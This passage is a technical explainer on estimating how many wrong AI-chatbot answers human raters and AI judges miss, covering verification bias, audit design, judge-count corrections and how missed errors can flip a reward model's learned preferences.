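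The bounds assume that the experts' verifications are correct. If the experts wrongly cleared some answers, the true number of errors could be above the upper bound. The bounds also assume that the company is interested only in these 10,000 answers. If the answers are a sample from a larger number of conversations, each bound needs an allowance for sampling error.

A second opinion on every answer can narrow the range. Rambachan and colleagues call this a proxy outcome, and one of their examples is whether a loan applicant defaulted on another debt. A company could run an AI critic on all of its answers. Suppose the critic agrees with the experts on 80% of the verified hard approvals and calls 30% of the unverified ones wrong. If it is also right about 80% of the unverified ones, the true error rate among them must be between 10% and 50%, because its mistakes on the other 20% could be all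 false alarms, all missed errors or a mixture. The group would then contain roughly 300 to 1,450 errors. This range is unreliable if the critic is less accurate on the unverified answers, which is quite likely if reviewers skipped the ones that are hard for everybody.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis (unrelated to the sensitivity of feedback) measures how much the result would change if verification were not missing at random. The analyst assumes the unverified answers are worse than the verified ones by some amount, recalculates the result, and repeats this for several amounts. A convenient scale for this difference is the odds of being wrong, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. Among the 25 verified hard approvals, the odds are 8 to 17.

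| Odds of being wrong among unverified hard approvals, relative to verified ones | Errors among the 2,900 approvals | Error rate for all hard answers | Share of hard errors that raters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 556 | 21% | 12% |
| Equal (missing at random) | 928 | 33% | 7.5% |
| Double | 1,402 | 49% | 5.1% |
| Triple | 1,691 | 59% | 4.2% |

Because reviewers checked so few of these answers, doubling the odds is nearly the same as assuming they checked right answers at twice the rate of wrong ones. Alonzo describes a 1993 extension of the Begg and Greenes method that corrects for such a difference, but it requires the ratio of the two checking rates, which the analyst usually doesn't know. Later methods build the shift in odds into a doubly robust estimate, or use a prior distribution for the ratio instead of a fixed value.

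"Twice as likely to be wrong" can mean twice the odds of an error or twice the error rate, so a team should state which it used. Rambachan and colleagues multiply the error rate instead of the odds. Doubling the rate from 32% to 64% gives 1,848 errors, while doubling the odds gives 1,402. A multiplier on the rate also can't exceed about 3.1, because the rate would then be above 100%.

Choosing a plausible multiplier is hard, but one approach is to compare it with the effect of a feature the company recorded. In the invented data, analysts who ignored checkability would have seen an error rate of 10% among all verified approvals, while the estimated rate among unverified ones was 16%. The odds of error differ by a factor of about 1.7. For a multiplier of 3 within the hard group, some unrecorded feature would have to matter considerably more than checkability did. That could happen, but the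 company can at least discuss what the feature might be.

Teams can also calculate how large the difference would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Rambachan and colleagues call this value the breakdown level. They calculate it for loan applications to an Australian bank, where a credit score appeared more accurate for people with higher incomes if the analysis ignored unrecorded differences between applicants.

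A company with the results in the invented example could reasonably doubt that hard answers are wrong more often than checkable ones, and still be confident that its raters miss a larger share of the errors in hard answers. Hard answers appeared to be wrong twice as often, 33% against 17%. Assuming the estimate for checkable answers is right, that difference would disappear if the unverified approvals of hard answers had about 36% of the odds of being wrong that the verified ones had. Raters also appeared to catch a much smaller share of the errors in hard answers. For that difference to disappear, the odds would have to be about one twenty-ninth of those among the verified approvals.

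These figures don't account for sampling error. Doubling the odds moves the interval for the hard approvals' error rate from 17–52% to 29–68%, so reporting the results honestly means giving an interval for each multiplier.

### Selection models

The other approach is to find something that changed which answers reviewers checked but was unrelated to whether the answers were right. Suppose reviewers check fewer answers on days when colleagues are ill. If the error rate among checked answers changes as they check more, we can learn something about the answers they usually skip.

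Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, turned this idea into a regression method and applied it to women's labour supply. He treated selection bias as the effect of a variable missing from the regression. Let Y be a numerical outcome, such as an expert's score for how serious an answer's errors are, and X the recorded features. Among verified answers,

E(Y | X, V = 1) = βX + c × φ(s)/Φ(s)

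The analyst first uses all the answers, verified or not, to estimate s, a score that rises with the chance of verification. Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at s, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of s. The analyst then calculates φ/Φ for each verified answer and adds it to the regression as a variable. Its coefficient, c, measures how much the unrecorded influences on verification and on Y vary together. If c is zero, the ordinary regression needed no correction. When the outcome is either right or wrong, analysts use a related model with two yes-or-no equations, one for whether an answer was verified and one for whether it was right.

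The formula assumes that the unrecorded influences follow a joint normal distribution, which nobody can check for answers that reviewers skipped. In practice the method also needs a variable, such as staff illness, that affects checking but not correctness. Without one, the extra variable φ(s)/Φ(s) can be separated from the features in X only because it is slightly curved, and the estimates can become very unstable. The method will also give the wrong answer if the chosen variable is related to correctness, as reviewers' workload would be if the busiest weeks were also when people asked the hardest tax questions.

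Kosinski and Barnhart's model for diagnostic tests, which Alonzo also describes, has separate regressions for who has the disease, how the test result depends on the disease, and whom doctors verify. If disease still predicts verification after the analyst accounts for the test result and other features, disease status is not missing at random. The data alone cannot establish this, so the conclusion depends on the model's other assumptions. For example, an analyst might assume that raters catch the same share of errors in cookery and tax law. If they actually catch fewer in tax law, the analyst could mistake the difference for selective checking.

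### Comparing reviewers who check at different rates

Differences between reviewers can supply the outside variation. In 1932, criminologists in New Jersey found that, among judges who were randomly assigned defendants, the most severe imprisoned 57.7% of those convicted and the most lenient 33.6%. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, count at least 136 studies that use such differences to estimate causal effects.

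Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 approved answers to each of two reviewers, who decide which ones to send to an expert panel. One sends 200, of which 20 turn out to be wrong. The other sends 600, of which 100 are wrong. The error rates among the answers they sent are 10% and 17%, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. Because the answers were assigned at random, the two sets should be equally good on average, so at least one reviewer's selection can't be typical of the set it came from. The missing-at-random assumption therefore fails, which the company couldn't have detected this way with only one reviewer.

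It's harder to say what the overall error rate is. The same four counts give different results under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Error rate for all approved answers |
|---|---|
| Only that the assignment was random and the panel is right | 10–50% |
| Errors keep rising in a straight line up to a reviewer who sends everything | 18% |
| Unrecorded features affect both reviewers' choices equally | 20% |
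| Joint normal distribution, as in a selection model | About 25% |

The 10–50% range comes from a method in *Learning under Selective Labels with Data from Heterogeneous Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023). Each reviewer's error rate is lowest if every unsent answer was right and highest if every unsent answer was wrong. That gives 2–82% for the first reviewer and 10–50% for the second. Because both received comparable answers, the true rate must lie in both ranges, apart from chance variation.

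The 20% is the 80 additional errors divided by the 400 additional answers sent. Chen and colleagues show that this ratio equals the overall error rate if each unrecorded feature of an answer changes both reviewers' chances of sending it by the same number of percentage points. They consider this a strong assumption that often fails. For example, a vague citation might make a cautious reviewer much more likely to send an answer but not affect a reviewer who would have sent it anyway.

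The ratio can even give an impossible error rate. If one reviewer sends 500 answers and 250 are wrong, while another sends 600 and 60 are wrong, the result is −190%. The first reviewer evidently looks for suspicious answers and the second for ones that are easy to confirm. The bounds still work well here, since the first reviewer's results show that at least 25% of answers are wrong and the second's show that at most 46% are.

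The machine-learning literature calls this the selective labels problem, after Lakkaraju and colleagues' *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court. In their proposed method, called contraction, the analyst takes the defendants released by the most lenient judge and removes those with the highest algorithmic risk scores until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The analyst then compares how often the remaining defendants fail to return with how often those released by the stricter judge do.

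A company could adapt contraction to test a tool for choosing which answers to check. It would let the tool pick 200 of the 600 answers the second reviewer sent, then compare the number of errors among them with the 20 the first reviewer found. This could help the company choose better checks, but it would still not know how many errors were in the 400 answers the second reviewer never sent. Even for its original purpose, contraction gives a single figure when the data are usually consistent with a range. Chen and colleagues conclude that the figure is likely to be biased, and Rambachan and colleagues describe it as one point within that range.

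All of these comparisons depend on how the company assigns answers to reviewers. Chyn and colleagues warn that assignment isn't random if some judges specialise in particular cases or sit at particular times. The same would be true if the company gave tax answers to a reviewer who used to be an accountant. A company can check whether its reviewers received similar mixtures of subjects, lengths and languages, but the answers could still differ in ways it didn't record. The comparisons also require that reviewers affect the recorded result only by choosing which answers to send to the expert panel. If they also rewrite the question for the panel, a difference in errors could come from the rewriting.

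A subtler problem is that decision-makers differ in skill as well as caution. Chan, in *Selection with Skills*, reports that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also had more missed cases among the patients they cleared. If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more often should have missed fewer. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, explain this with a model in which less skilled radiologists diagnose more readily because they know that missing pneumonia is worse than a false alarm. They estimate that skill accounts for 39% of the variation in decisions, and warn that ignoring it can make comparisons between decision-makers highly misleading.

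A reviewer who sends many answers to the panel may likewise be bad at judging which ones need checking. That makes the 18%, 20% and 25% estimates less reliable, because they all assume a regular relationship between how much reviewers send and what they find. The bounds still hold if someone else verifies the answers. If reviewers verify the answers themselves, the less skilled ones will also record some wrong answers as right, and the bounds can fail too.

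Some answers may look so clearly fine that no reviewer would send them for checking. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), by De-Arteaga and colleagues, points out that cases with no chance of being labelled are common under selective labels, which makes positivity a poor assumption. They propose filling in the missing labels where experts consistently make the same decision. This is sensible when the experts agree because they can all see the right answer. But if they approve a fluent answer about tax law because none of them can see what is wrong with it, the method will label the wrong answer as correct.

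## Auditing the answers that people approved

A company can estimate how many errors its users missed by verifying a random sample of the answers they approved. A computer has to draw the sample, and reviewers must not swap a drawn answer for an easier one. Verification is then missing at random even if the company failed to record something relevant about the answers, and the company knows the checking rate because it chose it. When reviewers pick the answers themselves, an analyst has to estimate the checking rate and assume that verification is missing at random. Reweighting the picked answers can't show whether that assumption is true.

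In the invented example with 10,000 answers, reviewers had checked 25 of the 2,900 approvals of hard-to-check answers. The share of wrong answers among the 2,900 could have been 19%, 32%, 48% or 58%, depending on how the unchecked ones differed from those 25. Checking a random sample of 135 would estimate the share to within about 8 points, enough to tell these figures apart. About 300 random checks would give a 95% interval 10 points wide, while worst-case bounds of that width would need 2,610 checks.

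An audit measures errors but removes few of them. If the estimates in the example are right, 300 well-placed audits would find about 56 of the 1,416 wrong approvals, and the rest would stay in the training data.

### Too few missed errors

The precision of an audit depends mostly on how many missed errors it finds. Cronin and Vickers showed this by simulating a screening study of 5,000 patients, about 10% of whom had the disease. They measured the test's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The true AUC in this dataset was 0.750.

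They then verified about 10% of the patients. The chance of verification depended only on the test score, rising from 0.6% in the lowest tenth of scores to 34% in the highest, so the missing-at-random condition held. They repeated the verification five times on the same patients and corrected each result with the Begg and Greenes method.

| Repetition | Patients verified in the lower half of scores | Missed cases found among them | Corrected AUC |
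|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 64 | 4 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 40 | 2 | 0.550 |
| 4 | 61 | 0 | 0.812 |
| 5 | 65 | 3 | 0.790 |

The lower half contained 99 patients with the disease. The same test on the same people looked excellent in one repetition and barely better than chance in another. The first and third repetitions each found two missed cases but gave quite different results, probably because the cases had different scores. Only about 3 of the 500 patients in the lowest tenth were verified, so one case found there would count as about 167 cases, while one just below the median would count as about 24.

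Across 2,000 simulated studies, the corrected AUC averaged 0.758, so the method had almost no bias. But the middle 95% of the estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860, compared with 0.728 to 0.774 when every patient was verified. Cronin and Vickers calculate that the 5,000-patient study was about as precise as a fully verified study of 100.

The bootstrapped 95% intervals contained the true value in only 77% of the simulations, because resampling can only reuse missed cases that are already in the sample. If the sample has none, every resample will also have none. A company that has found only a few missed errors should not trust a bootstrapped interval. A Wilson interval for each group's error rate is safer, since it has a sensible upper limit even when reviewers find no errors.

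Cronin and Vickers also changed which patients were verified. When they verified 10% of patients (about 500), spread almost evenly over the scores, the middle 95% of estimates ran from 0.677 to 0.820. When they verified 60% (3,000) but almost nobody in the lowest third of scores, the range was 0.552 to 0.819. The larger sample was less informative because it was concentrated on patients who already looked ill. A company that investigates every complaint but few approvals has the same problem.

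Published studies have had this problem too. A 2004 study of a self-administered test for cervical cancer found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one missed case would have lowered it to 70%. By contrast, a heart study that found 32 missed cases reported a sensitivity of 65%, and any number of missed cases from 25 to 40 would have kept it between 62% and 68%.

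When few approved answers are wrong, the 95% margin of error on the estimated error rate is roughly that rate times 2/√n, where n is the number of wrong answers the audit finds. With 25 errors found, the estimate could be off by about 40%, and with 100, by about 20%. If 1% of approvals are wrong, reviewers need to audit about 2,500 of them to find 25 errors. If they find none in 300 audits, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 90 wrong answers among 9,000 approvals.

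Cronin and Vickers suggest verifying a random sample of patients with negative tests, but they point out that this puts people who seem healthy through unnecessary and sometimes harmful procedures. Auditing a chatbot's answers takes only reviewers' time, so companies have much less excuse for not doing it.

### Dividing 300 audits

Suppose the company can afford 300 audits of its 9,000 approvals and wants to know how many of them are wrong. If group h has N answers, of which a share p are wrong, and reviewers audit n of them at random, the variance of the estimated total is

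Σ Nₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ

For a fixed number of audits, this is smallest when nₕ is proportional to Nₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), a rule called Neyman allocation. It gives more audits to larger groups and to groups whose error rate is closer to 50%, where it is harder to predict whether an answer is wrong.

| | Checkable approvals | Hard approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Answers (N) | 6,100 | 2,900 |
| Estimated share wrong (p) | 8% | 32% |
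| √(p(1 − p)) | 0.271 | 0.466 |
| N√(p(1 − p)) | 1,655 | 1,353 |
| Audits out of 300 | 165 | 135 |

The reviewers in the example checked 275 answers in one group and 25 in the other. Even if they had chosen randomly within each group, the estimated number of wrong approvals would have had a standard error of 288. Checking 165 and 135 instead would have reduced it to 174. Matching that precision with the original split would have taken about 830 audits instead of 300.

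Most of this gain comes from auditing more of the hard answers. If the company drew 300 of the 9,000 approvals at random, about 97 would be hard and the standard error would be 189. A company that never recorded how hard each answer was to check can therefore still run a good audit.

The calculation needs the error rates that the audit is meant to measure, but a rough guess is enough. The best number of hard audits stays between 119 and 140 for any error rate in the hard group's 17–52% interval. A company with no earlier checks could run a small random pilot first.

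Other goals need other splits. To compare the two groups' error rates as precisely as possible, the company should ignore their sizes and audit about 110 checkable and 190 hard answers. To estimate the hard group's 32% error rate to within 5 points, it needs

1.96² × 0.32 × 0.68 / 0.05² ≈ 330

audits in that group alone. This falls to about 300 after correcting for the group's finite size, since each audit leaves fewer of the 2,900 answers unknown. With 135 audits the margin is about 8 points.

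Hard answers usually also take longer to check. To account for this, the formula divides each group's allocation by the square root of the time per audit. If a checkable answer takes half an hour and a hard one two hours, the 165 checkable and 135 hard audits take about 350 hours in total. In the same time, reviewers could audit 268 checkable and 109 hard answers and reduce the standard error from 174 to 164. The extra time justifies auditing somewhat fewer hard answers, but still far more than 25.

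### What settles whether an answer is wrong

The arithmetic so far assumes that the auditors are always right. Suppose instead that an expert panel recognises 90% of wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 5% of right ones. Among the hard approvals, it would report an error rate of 32.2%, close to the true 32%, because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. Among the checkable approvals, where 8% are wrong, it would report 11.8%, because wrongly rejected answers would add 4.6 percentage points and missed errors would remove only 0.8. A panel accurate enough to audit a group with many errors can therefore substantially overestimate the error rate in a group with few.

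Panels also tend to miss the errors that raters missed, since the same fluent explanation can fool both. The audit then overestimates how many errors raters catch. To look for these shared misses, two people can audit some of the answers independently. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, asked two annotators to read the same 80 conversations with a food-ordering chatbot. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one annotator had missed a real defect. If their chances of noticing a defect were independent, both would have missed about one more defective conversation. But a defect that one person overlooks is usually hard for another person to notice too, so the real number is probably higher.

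The company could also strengthen the standard by picking 40 of the audited answers at random and letting experts check them without a time limit. If the experts overturn 6 of the 40 verdicts, the quick audit is unreliable, and the company can use the 40 answers to estimate how often it is wrong.

Later outcomes don't depend on anyone's impression of the text. If the tax authority rejects a deduction that the chatbot recommended, that is strong evidence against the answer. Acceptance is much weaker evidence in its favor, because the authority examines few returns closely. Outcomes also arrive late, and only for users who followed the advice.

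Formal proof is the strongest standard where it applies, provided that someone confirms that the formal statement means what the answer claimed.

A company will often need a different standard for each subject. It should then check a random subset of answers by two methods to estimate how much of the difference in error rates between subjects comes from the methods. Reviewers should also record whether they used AI tools to find errors, since this changes the standard.

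Reviewers won't be able to settle every audited answer, and dropping the unsettled ones would mean the sample was no longer random. Suppose reviewers audit 135 hard approvals, find 35 wrong and 80 right, and cannot settle the other 20. The error rate among the settled answers is 30%, but the rate in the whole sample could be from 26% to 41%, depending on how many of the other 20 are wrong. The company should report that range, plus a margin for sampling error.

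### The answer key to Humanity's Last Exam

Developers judge AI models against answer keys that may have had little checking. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists in many fields. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Because the questions are meant to be at the limit of human expertise, many of the answers rest on the word of the person who wrote them.

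The exam's selection rule probably raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys. A question could enter the exam only if leading models failed it, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the key is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions had a wrong key, and models failed all of these but only 20% of the others. Then about 21% of the accepted questions would have a wrong key.

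In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI analysis to audit the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In response, FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

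In their reply, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of questions in the whole exam and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer counts as disagreement. These figures and FutureHouse's 29% measure different things. Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of error, because experts can reject a correct key or accept a wrong one. But even if only 18% of the keys in these subjects are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 82%.

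Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba later checked all 2,500 questions in *HLE-Verified* (2026). They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the wording or the written solution, not the answer. On the revised questions where the problem or the answer changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. On the whole exam, models typically gained 7 to 10 points.

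These gains may partly reflect how Zhai and colleagues found the errors. They had several leading models attempt each question eight times and treated strong disagreement with the answer key as a sign that the key might be wrong. Human experts made the final decisions, but a wrong key that matched the models' own mistake would have attracted less attention, so corrections found this way will tend to raise models' scores.

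The revised exam has its own verification bias. Zhai and colleagues revised questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could settle the answer. They marked as uncertain roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers to engineering and humanities questions that failed the first check. A developer who keeps only the 1,811 accepted or revised questions will mostly test models on subjects where answers are easier to verify.

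### Correcting an AI judge's count

Because experts are expensive, many companies use an AI judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. A judge can read all 9,000 approvals, but its count of errors will be wrong if it makes mistakes. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let e be the true error rate, and let Se and Sp be the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The share it calls wrong, a, consists of the errors it catches and the right answers it rejects:

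a = e × Se + (1 − e)(1 − Sp)

Solving for e gives

e = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

To estimate Se and Sp, the company has experts verify a *calibration set* of answers and compares the judge's verdicts with the experts' verdicts. It will be tempted to choose answers that experts can verify quickly.

Suppose the judge passes 95% of right answers in every subject. It catches 80% of the errors in checkable answers but only 30% of those in hard ones. In the example, 33% of the hard answers are wrong. The judge calls 0.33 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.05 = 13% of them wrong. If the company calibrated it on checkable answers, the corrected rate is

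(0.1325 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 11%

The corrected estimate is further from the truth than the judge's raw count. The estimate for the checkable answers is correct, at 17%, so the hard answers appear more reliable even though they are wrong twice as often. When only the assumed Se is wrong, the corrected rate equals the true rate multiplied by the real value of Se + Sp − 1 and divided by the assumed value. Here that ratio is 0.25/0.75, so the company reports a third of the true rate.

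In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend this correction and give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judged answers and the calibration set. They simulated a judge that passed 90% of right answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration answers. Their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every level of accuracy they tried, while intervals around the raw count almost never did.

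Another test of the method used Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The correction brought a GPT-4.1-mini judge's estimated win rates close to those from the users' votes. But this test treats the votes as the truth. A company worried that its users approve wrong answers can't calibrate its judge on those users' verdicts, because the corrected estimates would miss the same errors the users did.

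The Rogan–Gladen formula doesn't require the calibration set to have the same error rate as the answers being judged. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate stays unbiased, apart from small-sample error, if the judge's chances of recognising right and wrong answers are the same in both sets. They acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could break this condition, and suggest calibrating separately within groups. In the example, the company would need experts to verify a sample of hard answers, which is the expensive work it hoped to avoid.

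Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide the calibration set. The ratio of wrong to right answers should be roughly

(share the judge calls wrong / share it passes) × √((1 − Se) / (1 − Sp))

For the checkable answers in the example, this means about 60 wrong and 140 right answers in a set of 200. Nobody knows which answers are wrong before verifying them, so at an error rate of 17%, finding 60 wrong ones takes about 350 verifications, unless the company already has a collection of known errors. Such a collection usually lacks the hardest errors, so calibrating on it makes the estimate of Se too high.

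### When a judge adds to an audit

If experts have to verify a random sample anyway, the company could use their results directly, without the judge. Lee and colleagues compare the two options for the same number of expert verdicts. They assume that the judge can grade unlimited answers and is equally good at recognising right and wrong ones. Even then, it has to be correct more than about 85% of the time before the corrected count is more precise than the experts' sample alone. If 20% of answers are wrong, it needs about 89%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to improve on the experts' sample, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

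There is a better way to combine the two. Prediction-powered inference takes the share of unaudited answers that the judge calls wrong, then adds the average difference between the experts' and the judge's verdicts in the audit. It works much like the doubly robust estimate described earlier, with the judge's verdict as the prediction. A tuned version uses a number λ to control how much the judge counts:

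error rate = experts' rate in the audit + λ × (judge's rate on unaudited answers − judge's rate in the audit)

Setting λ = 0 gives the audit alone, and setting λ = 1 gives the untuned method. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the untuned method already has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. For right-or-wrong verdicts, no other well-behaved estimator can be more precise than this one with the best λ unless it makes further assumptions.

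Chen and colleagues' formulas can be applied to the 300 audits planned above. The table is based on the assumption that the judge performs as well on approved answers as on other answers of the same difficulty.

| Method | Standard error, checkable approvals (165 audits) | Standard error, hard approvals (135 audits) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 2.1 points | 4.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.0 points | 4.1 points |
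| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 1.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on the audit | 2.5 points | 11.2 points |

With the tuned method, the judge makes the 165 checkable audits about as informative as 280 audits without it. The 135 hard audits, which cover the answers the company knows least about, become only as informative as about 150. A weak judge does little harm to this method, but it makes the Rogan–Gladen estimate much noisier. Rogan–Gladen divides by Se + Sp − 1, which is only 0.25 for the hard answers, so it multiplies every sampling error by four.

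These results require the audited answers to be a random sample of the answers in question. If the company audits only checkable answers, it applies the judge's average error on those to answers that are hard to check, so prediction-powered inference also fails.

### Reusing a calibration

Companies also save money by calibrating a judge once and using the result for several chatbots. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the errors made by an old version of a chatbot and 30% of those made by a new one, whose mistakes are subtler. If 20% of the old version's answers and 33% of the new version's are wrong, the shared calibration gives estimated error rates of 20% and 11%, so the new version appears nearly twice as good although it is worse.

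Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this failure using Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. In simulations, one model was 5 points more accurate than the other. When the judge's J was 0.3 on one model's answers and 0.6 on the other's, the Rogan–Gladen correction with a shared calibration had a larger bias than the uncorrected comparison, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. The tuned prediction-powered method, which had separate calibration data for each model, remained fairly reliable.

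The failure also occurred with real models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

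In biology, Mistral Large judged Gemma 3's answers with accuracy close to chance. Both judges did much worse on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's in this subject, so any bias Gemma 4 has towards a related model can't be the whole explanation. One biology comparison that used a shared calibration identified the wrong model as better, and its confidence interval excluded a tie.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between them and an interval for that difference. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, because a small calibration set gives a wide interval. Estimating J for both models also requires expert verdicts on both models' answers, which reduces the saving. A company that wants to reuse a calibration across subjects should make the same comparison between checkable and hard answers.

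### A judge in production

Zhang and colleagues studied a food-ordering chatbot for a coffee brand in Singapore. The company ran an AI judge alongside an automatic gate that decided whether each test conversation passed. In one batch, human reviewers identified nine recurring problems, of which the gate had caught two. In another batch, the gate passed all 100 conversations, but the reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. Across all batches, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the gate caught about 18% of recurring problems.

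This result measures the whole system, and the judge itself detected more. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or order confirmation. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate did not use these scores and failed a conversation only if the chatbot stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. A company with a similar system should read its judge's notes before paying for a better judge, and check some of them, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many were false alarms.

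The exact percentages probably don't apply elsewhere, because the study covers one chatbot and the company generated the conversations with a program that favoured complicated orders. Those orders involved many problems that depend on several turns, such as a cart that no longer matches what the customer asked for. The gate was worst at catching these problems, so it might catch a larger share of the problems in ordinary conversations.

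The Rogan–Gladen formula also cannot handle the batch with no failures. If a is zero, the numerator is Sp − 1, so the estimated error rate is zero or negative, although the human reviewers had found 23 defects. With a few flags, the formula gives only a very uncertain estimate. If a gate flags 10% of conversations and catches between 18% and 22% of the bad ones, the true rate of bad conversations is 45–56% if it never flags a good one. If it wrongly flags 5% of good conversations, the true rate is 29–38%. To choose between these ranges, somebody has to verify a random sample of conversations, including ones that the gate passed.

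## What a reward model learns from partly checked preferences

An audit measures the false approvals in a dataset but doesn't remove most of them, and the company may still train a reward model on that data. If raters miss enough of the errors in answers on a subject, the reward model will learn to score wrong answers above right ones.

### How missed errors reverse a score

Suppose a rater compares two answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. With probability d, the rater notices the error and picks the right answer. Otherwise the rater goes by appearance and picks the right answer with probability q. The right answer therefore wins with probability

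p = d + (1 − d)q

Let g be the reward model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. The Bradley–Terry model from the first section predicts that the right answer wins with probability σ(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)). Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the raters' actual choices. Averaged over many pairs of this kind, this loss is

−p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(g))

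Its slope is σ(g) − p, so the loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals p. Solving for g gives

g = log(p / (1 − p))

The table shows the result when q is 0.4, meaning that the wrong answers look slightly better than the right ones.

| Errors that raters notice (d) | Right answer wins (p) | Learned gap (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | +2.75 |
| 50% | 70% | +0.85 |
| 16.7% | 50% | 0 |
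| 10% | 46% | −0.16 |
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 |

The gap changes sign where p is one half, which happens at

d = (1 − 2q) / (2(1 − q))

With q = 0.4, raters must notice more than 1/6 of the errors to keep the gap positive. With q = 0.2, where appearance favours the wrong answers more strongly, they must notice more than 37.5%. The threshold is never above one half, so raters who notice most errors always teach the model the right order. If q is one half or more, the order is never reversed, but the gap still shrinks as raters miss more errors.

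Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because it makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order. At d = 0.1, right answers would win a majority by luck in about 18% of datasets with 100 comparisons, but in only about 0.5% of datasets with 1,000.

The small negative gap across all pairs can also include a much larger one in some of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose that raters who miss the error always pick the more confident answer, and that the wrong answer is the more confident one in 60% of pairs. That gives q = 0.4, as before. In those 60% of pairs, the right answer wins only if the rater notices the error, which at d = 0.1 happens 10% of the time, a gap of −2.20. In the other 40% the right answer always wins, so the gap across all pairs is only −0.16. A reward model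 that can distinguish a confident tone from a hesitant one could learn the larger gap.

A preference label doesn't show whether the rater went by correctness or tone. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry objective contains only the choice, not the qualities that decided it, so the model has to rely on patterns across similar pairs. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models to predict human choices in a public dataset from Anthropic, and all had an AUC below 0.74. Adding four simple features (length, signs of refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt) raised the best result to 0.84. The new models predicted raters' choices better, but this doesn't show that they were better at recognising right answers, because a model that had learned raters' bias towards long answers would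 also have a higher AUC.

The values of d here are illustrative, not measured. The derivation assumes that raters who notice an error always reject the answer containing it. When both answers in a pair are wrong and raters notice neither error, the pair carries information only about appearance.

### When labels are only missing

Missing labels do much less harm than wrong ones, under certain conditions. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of mismatches. Each mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often raters prefer one answer and how often the model predicts they will, weighted by how often that pair appears in the data. If the model can match every preference exactly, all the divergences can be zero at once, so it doesn't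 matter how often each pair appears.

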